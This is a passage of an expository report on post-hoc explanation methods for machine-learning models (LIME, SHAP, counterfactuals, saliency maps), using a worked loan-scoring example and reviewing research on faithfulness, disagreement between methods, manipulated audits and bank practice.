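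1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can understand and that a program can switch on or off, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case with some components switched off at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

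In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, L measures how badly g reproduces f near the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For a weighted sum, L adds up π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the altered copies z. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance about 2%.

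Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that risk factors get a higher weight when altering their values produces similar outputs. But in the original method, each altered copy gets a single weight, which depends only on how close its inputs are to those of the case being explained.

For the refused applicant, the components are income and debt, and switching one off means replacing it with the average. There are only four possible copies, so LIME can use each of them once and needs no random sampling. If one switched-off component counts as a distance of 1 and two as √2, the results are:

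| Width σ | Income | Debt | Applicant's score according to the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.6 | −39.6 | 20.0 |
| 1 | −4.6 | −34.6 | 21.4 |
| Very large | 0 | −30 | 25.0 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME mostly compares the applicant with people who differ in one respect. Someone with the same debt and an average income scores 30, so the applicant's income seems to lower the score by 10 points. With a very wide neighbourhood, all four combinations count equally. The applicant's income adds 10 points at average debt and removes 10 at high debt, so income seems to have no effect. Each row is the best possible fit for its width, but a lender using the first row might tell the applicant that income was one reason for the refusal, while a lender using the last row would not.

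Besides the width, the user chooses the components, what "off" means, how many altered copies to make and how many terms the explanation may have. In their experiments, Ribeiro and his co-authors fixed the number of terms in advance, used a statistical procedure called the lasso to pick the components and then fitted the weights. The choice of components limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will reveal that it relies on the colour, because the colour is in every patch. A weighted sum will also fit poorly if the model curves sharply even close to the case. The user can at least measure this by checking how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs for the altered copies.

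The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and how long the model takes to process each one, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

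LIME revealed a fault that ordinary testing had missed in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it sort messages from elsewhere. A developer looking for this sort of error probably does not need a word's weight to be exactly right.

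### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. When they are used to explain a model's output, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between that output and a typical one. The refused applicant scored 20 and the average applicant scored 50, so the method divides the difference of −30 between income and debt.

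It starts from the average applicant and puts in the real values one at a time. The effect of each value depends on the order, so the method tries every order and takes the average:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 20 − 60 = −40 | −30 |
| Debt, then income | 20 − 30 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 | −30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −30 | −30 |

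For M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

s! (M − s − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the output the model would be expected to give if only the inputs in S were known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half.

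Income gets zero here because its effects in the two contexts, +10 and −10 points, average to zero. The average is correct, but it describes two opposite effects poorly. An applicant who reads that income contributed nothing could easily conclude that the model ignores income, or that a different income would have made no difference, but with this debt and an average income, the score would have been 30.

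SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a way of applying these values to machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one number per input. They proved that only one explanation of this kind has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the contributions add up exactly to the model's output.
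- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input matters more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

The Shapley values are the explanation that satisfies all three properties. LIME with a very wide neighbourhood also gave 0 and −30 in the credit example, but its simple model gave the applicant a score of 25, so it lacked local accuracy.

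People often cite this proof as a reason to prefer SHAP, and it does remove some arbitrary choices. However, it applies only after the user has decided what happens when an input is missing. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with successful applicants, who earn €30,000 and owe €5,000 on average. The formula gives someone with those figures a score of 60. The Shapley values are then +5 for income and −45 for debt, which add up to the new gap of −40. Income now counts slightly in the applicant's favour. Both sets of values satisfy all three properties, but the first explains why this applicant did worse than the average applicant, and the second explains why they did worse than the people who got loans.

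Anyone calculating v(S) must also choose how to handle related inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the inputs in S. If the lender knows only that an applicant earns €40,000, and people with that income owe €15,000 on average, the applicant's expected score is 40. The table has 60 because it combines that income with the average debt of all applicants. The usual shortcuts also treat inputs as independent, which makes the calculation much easier but can mean running the model on combinations that hardly ever occur.

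Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every input and exceeds a billion with thirty inputs. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's. It forces the explanation to be exact when no inputs are known and when all of them are. Among the other combinations, it gives the most weight to those with very few inputs or nearly all of them, because a single input's effect is clearest there.

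In the credit example, the score with only income known suggests a contribution of +10 for income, and the score with only debt known suggests −20 for debt. Those add up to −10, but the total has to be −30. The regression splits the missing −20 equally between the two, which gives 0 for income and −30 for debt, as before.

Faster versions exist for particular types of model. In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value is the input's weight multiplied by how far the input is from its average. If a score deducted 3 points for every €1,000 of debt, an applicant with €10,000 more debt than average would get a Shapley value of −30 for debt, whatever their income. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP combines values for small parts of the network into values for the whole, but this relies on further approximations.

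Firms may simplify the numbers again before showing them to customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the international insurance supervisors in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. A statement in this form for the refused applicant would give debt 100% and income 0%. It would leave out the comparison with the average applicant and would not show that income had any effect.

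### Counterfactual explanations

For the refused applicant, one counterfactual explanation is that with average debt and the same income, the score would have been 60 and the lender would have approved the loan. People can understand this without knowing what a contribution or a baseline is.

The applicant's debt did not need to change all the way to the average, though. With an income of €40,000, the formula simplifies to 60 − 40b, which reaches 40 when b is 0.5. The applicant would therefore have got the loan with a debt of €15,000.

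Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the search for the smallest change into a general procedure in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Let x be the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data and y′ the output the applicant wanted. The procedure looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the altered data produce an output far from the desired one, and the second when the altered data are far from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A program starts from random values of x′ and adjusts them step by step, much as training adjusts a model's parameters, but the model itself stays fixed. It then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Since a search can get stuck on a solution that is better only than those near it, the program repeats the search from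 different starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The main choice is how to measure the distance d. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. A change of €1,000 then counts for less in an input that varies widely. Minimising this sum also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

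They demonstrated the effect of this choice on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam and their race. One student had a predicted grade well below average. The search for what would have brought the prediction up to average gave a different answer for each distance:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
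|---|---|---|
| Student's real values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unadjusted distance gave an impossible grade average, since American grades normally stop at around 4. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so a huge change in grades looked small. The last distance gave the clearest explanation, which was that the student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.9.

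The first searches also produced meaningless values for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Allowing only 0 and 1 and choosing the closer solution fixed this. For both black students in the table, the result then included changing race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged would not prove that the predictions were independent of race.

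The choice of distance could matter just as much to the refused applicant. If debt stayed at €20,000, the formula would also give a score of 40 for an income of €20,000. So the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that earning half as much would have got them the loan, which would be terrible advice. Under the suggested distance, the lower income would even be the "closest" counterfactual if incomes varied more than four times as much as debts. A lender can prevent such results by fixing some inputs or allowing them to move in only one direction, but its own judgement about what is reasonable then becomes part of the explanation.

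The procedure also changes each input as if the others would stay the same. In a second experiment, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used a network that predicted diabetes from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The explanation for one woman was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. They did not model how she could change her insulin level or what else would change with it. They argued that an accurate causal model is very hard to build, and that a person can use the simpler statement to check their data for errors. That is reasonable for checking data, but recourse also requires knowing how a change to one input would affect the others. In the credit example, someone who took a second job to pay off debt would also change their income, which would affect their score.

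The search is efficient for neural networks because a program can calculate which direction to move each input. Decision trees need a different kind of search because their output changes in sudden jumps. For images, the smallest change that alters the label is often barely visible, and researchers who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same calculation to find it. A statement that the label would have changed if certain pixels had been very slightly different may be true, but it explains almost nothing to a person.

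### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that would affect a network's output most if they changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a network's score for one class, such as "dog". Close to a given image, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates this score, and the weights are the score's gradient, meaning its rate of change with respect to each pixel. The value of the map at a pixel is

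M = max |∂S/∂I|

where S is the class score, I is the brightness of the pixel in one colour channel, and the maximum is over the red, green and blue channels. Networks already calculate gradients during training by working backwards from the output, a procedure called backpropagation. A saliency map needs only one such backward pass, so it is far cheaper than thousands of runs of the model.

To make a saliency map, the user has to choose which class to explain and whether to use its raw score or its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "cat" has fallen, so using the raw score keeps the explanation to one class. The map shows only the size of each gradient, so a bright pixel could be evidence for or against the class.

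Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps contained useful information by using them to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. The network had been trained only on labels such as "dog", with no information about where the dog was in the picture. The method still located the object correctly within five guesses in 53.6% of images, compared with 70.1% for the winner, which had been trained on locations. This is good evidence that the maps often point to the right object, but weaker evidence about how the network uses the parts of the image they highlight.

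The same calculation works for the credit formula. At the applicant's values, the score falls by 10 for each extra €10,000 of income and by 40 for each extra €10,000 of debt. LIME approaches these numbers as its neighbourhood narrows, since both methods describe how the score changes very close to the applicant's values. Neither number is a share of the score, and they don't add up to the gap of −30.

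Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), does produce shares that add up. The user chooses a baseline, for example a completely black image, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the real image, collecting gradients on the way. The share of each input is

(x − x′) × average of ∂F/∂x along the line

where x is the input's real value, x′ its baseline value and F the network's output. For the refused applicant, the line runs from average income and debt to the real values. The gradient for income falls steadily from +10 to −10, so its average is 0. The gradient for debt goes from −20 to −40, with an average of −30. The results equal the Shapley values for this formula, although the two methods can disagree for other models.

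*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) discusses alternatives to the straight-line route. These keep the guarantee that the shares add up but may treat interchangeable inputs differently. A route that changed the applicant's income first and their debt afterwards would give +10 and −40, which also add up to −30. Integrated gradients needs one backward pass for every point at which the program calculates the gradient, so usually dozens or more.

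Plain saliency maps of real photographs tend to look like scattered dots, and two popular methods try to make them easier to read. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. Its inventors got sharper maps with noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to a review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The user chooses the amount of noise and the number of copies, mainly by how good the resulting map looks. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit responds to a larger region of the image than in earlier layers. It produces a coarse map of the regions that mattered for a class, such as the part of a photograph that contains the dog.

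### Which methods firms use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method. The most common were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs overall, so it gives only a global explanation. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

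SHAP's popularity makes sense given the models these firms use. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of AI uses in the survey, more than three times the share of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Gradient boosting predicts accurately from tables of data, but its models are very hard to interpret. Despite the name, they have no usable gradient with respect to the inputs, so saliency methods don't work on them, but SHAP and LIME do because they need only the model's outputs.

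The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks mainly used tree-based models for both purposes and used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. Most of the banks used explainability tools to monitor their models. The sample was small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it.

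The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports what the banks said about themselves. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reached decisions, partly by measuring how much each input contributed. Others could name the main risk drivers behind an output but could not explain the process in detail. The banks had no common understanding of what explainability meant in practice. They also disagreed about what it meant to keep a "human in the loop", and for some it meant having someone explain a credit decision if the customer asked.

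Many lenders still avoid the problem by using older models. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that logistic regression and similar models remain the dominant way to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, mainly because people can interpret them directly. Academic studies of more complex credit models often add SHAP or LIME.

Generative AI has not replaced the kinds of model these methods suit. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, classical machine learning was still the most widely adopted type of AI in finance, at 75%, followed by generative AI at 71%. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, and they gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

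## Whether an explanation is true to the model

The refused applicant in the loan example could learn that a high income lowered the score by 10 points, made no difference or raised it by 5, depending on the method and the comparison. All three results follow from the model. A lender that must report its real reasons therefore needs a way to tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents what the model did.

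### Three measures that can conflict

Researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness by changing the inputs and checking whether the model responds as the explanation would lead a reader to expect. They can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons, because nobody has a readable record of those for a black box. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common checks. In all three, x stands for the case and s for the model's score for the output it gave.

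Infidelity applies to feature attributions. The evaluator subtracts some change I from the inputs and compares the effect that the attribution φ predicts with the effect on the model:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The other two checks apply to a short list R of inputs offered as the reasons, such as the top two in an attribution:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the inputs in R)

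comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the inputs in R)

A good list of inputs has a low sufficiency score, because those inputs alone nearly reproduce the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output changes greatly without them.

Even a single measure, infidelity, can rank two explanations differently depending on whether the evaluator resets inputs separately or together. For the refused applicant, the gradient is −10 for income and −40 for debt, and the Shapley values are 0 and −30. If the evaluator resets one input at a time to the average, the gradient predicts every change in the model's output exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while that of the Shapley values is 100. If the evaluator resets both inputs together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has an infidelity of 400.

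Shanklin and her or his co-authors proved that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

 

Their example, in which Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four on/off inputs and a score of 20 when all four are on, compares three attributions:

| Attribution to the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
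|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The attribution with an infidelity of 0 correctly gives the effect of switching off any single input, but its top two inputs alone produce a model score of only 1. The model is ordinary in that switching an input on never lowers its score.

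Shanklin and colleagues argue that what an explanation means should depend on what it is for, and they do not conclude that some of the measures are wrong. A faithful explanation has to be correct, but no one can check that until people settle what the explanation means. A list of reasons can mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it. An attribution can be a prediction of how the output would change if the inputs changed, or just a ranking of the inputs. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that a firm free to choose its own measure can pick one that makes its explanations look good. A regulator that requires faithful explanations would need to specify the measure or make firms justify their choice.

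### How bank researchers proposed to choose reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a procedure in 2022 for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as a case study. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
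3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference affects which factors rank highest. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify, and a very strong applicant far exceeds what approval required. The official commentary on Regulation B partly supports them, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure can use such a reference.

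Interactions between factors are harder to deal with. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default when they occur together, but nothing separately. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with the two largest reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

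Which notice is better depends on the measure of faithfulness. The bank's choice, delinquency and inquiries, does better on sufficiency because those factors alone account for 5.5 of the 9.5 total, while the alternative, delinquency and credit use, accounts for only 3. The alternative does better on comprehensiveness because removing its factors would lower the total by 7, compared with 5.5 for the bank's choice.

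Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also leave out factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Comprehensiveness seems closer to what Congress wanted, since one purpose of the notices is to help people find errors, but the regulation does not prescribe a method.

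### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Researchers can sometimes show that an explanation has little to do with the model, even without an agreed measure of faithfulness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and draws a new saliency map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the test destroys that learning.

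The other test is to train a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise the labels and reach over 95% accuracy on its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore also look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the parameters were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. A viewer who sees a crisp outline of a bird may think the network recognised the bird, when the map has only traced the edges in the photograph.

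In the integrated gradients maps, the shape of the bird remained visible after the test had randomised many layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss the change in signs.

A map can pass these tests and still be wrong, because the tests only check that it depends on the network. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images used. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. This weakens the general case against the method, but a user would still need to know which kind of task they had. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling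 Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when the parameters were random.

### Disagreement between methods

Another way to look for unfaithful explanations is to compare several methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

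The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets:

- For a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that they tended to put the inputs in opposite orders.
- For a classifier of news texts, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
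- For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, consistently agreed with each other. So did integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, which both measure each input's share of the output.

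In practice, users often don't know which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much disagreement to allow. This would make the explanations easier to use, but it would not show that they are faithful to the model, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

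### Explanations that change with retraining

A firm that settles on one method can still get different explanations from different versions of its model. Training involves random choices, and when two inputs carry much the same information, these choices can determine which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can have all of these properties:

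- **Faithful:** it matches the order of importance in each model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of inputs, without ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce two nearly equally good models, one relying more on input A and the other more on input B. A faithful and complete ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it cannot be stable. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave A and B tied. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

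Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 rounds of training on the same data, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest of the time. The theorem is about a model's overall ranking, but they expect the reasons in adverse action notices to vary in the same way. Each notice could be faithful to the model that produced it, but the main reason given to the applicant would still depend on a random number used in training.

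They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values. This reduced reversals to below 1%, and the method reports ties between inputs that cannot be separated using the data. The average helps an analyst who wants to know what matters in the data. It is less suitable for a notice, because it describes 25 models and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant. A lender could reduce this mismatch by using all 25 models to make the decision.

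### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a firm could hide a discriminatory model from an examiner who uses LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely on altered copies of real cases. Many of these copies look unlike any real person, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise them. They then used it to send real cases to a discriminatory model and altered copies to a harmless one.

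The discriminatory model used nothing but race or gender. The table shows how often the harmless input took its place at the top of the explanation:

| Dataset | Hidden input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | White share of the population | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless model used two inputs instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, the rule that the contributions must add up to the model's output. This rule tends to spread the contributions over several inputs.

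The version that fooled LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory model in every test case, but the version that fooled SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The attack also fails if the firm cannot tell altered copies from real cases, so more realistic copies would make explanations harder to manipulate. Researchers have since proposed methods meant to resist the attack, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

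An examiner could also have found the discrimination without any explanation, by comparing the combined model's decisions across groups, because it still treated real people differently by race or gender. The experiment is strong evidence that a harmless-looking LIME or SHAP report does not rule out discrimination.

### Explanations from someone with opposing interests

Slack and colleagues' examiner could at least run the explanation method, but a customer usually has to accept whatever explanation the company sends. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them a different reason.

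They assume that the customer can check only whether the explanation fits their own data and the decision they received. The company first makes its decision with a discriminatory model. It then builds a second model that uses only permitted inputs and gives the same decision for this customer, and it explains the second model instead. Such a model always exists if there is at least one permitted input, because it only has to match one decision. An extreme version would reject people with exactly this customer's permitted data and accept everyone else. The researchers also show how to do this with decision trees, which give more ordinary-looking reasons.

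A false explanation of this kind must create inconsistencies somewhere. If a lender blames an applicant's debts, someone else with the same permitted data may have got the loan, but the applicant would have to find that person. Using a neural network and German credit data, Le Merrer and Trédan found that a user making several requests would have a low chance of spotting an inconsistency in practical settings. The expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case wanted the agency to give CK a list of comparable scores, which would have made this kind of check easier. An auditor with access to the real model would not face the same limit. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest that cryptography might let companies prove which model they had explained.

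A company may not need to lie to mislead, because it can choose which explanation to give. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where those giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A developer looking for errors has every reason to choose the most informative method, but a bank that expects a refused customer to challenge its decision has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

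Post hoc methods leave a lot of room for that choice. A lender that would rather not discuss a refused applicant's income could use Shapley values with the average applicant as the baseline and truthfully report a contribution of zero. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and that an examiner with enough access to do so would often learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion would have to forbid black boxes in such settings.

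A regulator could reduce companies' discretion by prescribing the method, its settings and the comparison group. This would stop them from choosing a convenient explanation case by case, but they could still design their models with the prescribed method in mind, much as Slack and colleagues did.

### What a feature attribution cannot reveal

Feature attributions can be no better than guessing for predicting what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A positive attribution for income, for instance, may not mean that earning more would raise the score, although people often interpret it that way.

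The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up one function per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose someone wants to distinguish between two ways in which the output could respond to one input within a distance δ of its present value, such as rising or falling. They see only the attribution. The theorem makes two assumptions:

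1. The input can take values beyond that range on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the area just outside it.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either response inside the range with any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

For every complete and linear method, and every rule for drawing a conclusion from the attribution, it follows that

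specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting the first response when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values across all possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

The proof relies on a complete attribution's dependence on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues can give the input any attribution they like by changing the model only outside the range, so they can construct a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. The refused applicant's Shapley value of zero for income is a mild form of the same problem.

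Training might rarely produce the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages for the very simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline for which the average of xⁿ is between one half and one, the attribution has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of these models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer from the attributions whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

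SHAP may still calculate its numbers correctly, but they divide a difference among the inputs rather than predict the effect of a change. For small enough changes, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish an input that matters from one that hardly does. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the input and examining the results. A lender can easily do this, but an applicant normally can't.

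### Which models allow informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address a more general question in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, and revised their answer in November 2026. They start with the set of models that the recipient of an explanation considers possible. Learning the model's output for one case reduces this set to F_predict, the models that give the same output. An explanation reduces it further to F_explain, the models for which the same explanation is also valid.

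An explanation is informative if it tells the recipient something about the model's outputs for other cases. More exactly, for a random sample S of n cases,

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

This means that there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one combination of outputs. The standard is very low, so failing it is a serious matter. The main results are:

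| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even if their gradients are bounded; all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradients that can change only at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth, and additive models made from them | Trees with a maximum depth |
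| Rule with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Rule without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with a maximum depth; functions with a known maximum rate of change, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

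The "rules" are anchors, explanations that describe a group of cases that mostly get the same output, such as everyone with a low income and high debt. The theorems cover tabular data and assume that it has a positive density, so no region of possible cases has zero probability. The gradient results also require a closed and bounded input space. The SHAP results use exact values from the common version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones.

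The negative results all arise because a sufficiently complex model can produce the required explanation for one case and any outputs for a finite sample of others. No number of further explanations fixes this, although for rules with exceptions that holds only if the groups do not overlap. Even additive models can have this problem. SHAP correctly gives each curve's contribution at the applicant's values, but if the curves can jump anywhere, this reveals nothing about an applicant who earns one euro more.

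A closest counterfactual avoids the problem because every case nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Practical search methods usually can't guarantee this. They return a nearby case with a different decision, which is the weaker kind of counterfactual in the table.

Whether these results apply to a real explanation depends partly on what the recipient knows. If they know the maximum depth of a decision tree, SHAP becomes informative in the formal sense, but possibly not by much. The proof for trees of depth K uses samples of about 2ᴷ cases, which is more than a billion for a depth of 30. The theorems also cover models that training would almost never produce. Someone who could safely assume that trained models rarely behave so erratically might therefore learn more from an explanation than the theorems imply. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version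 of the theory to future research.

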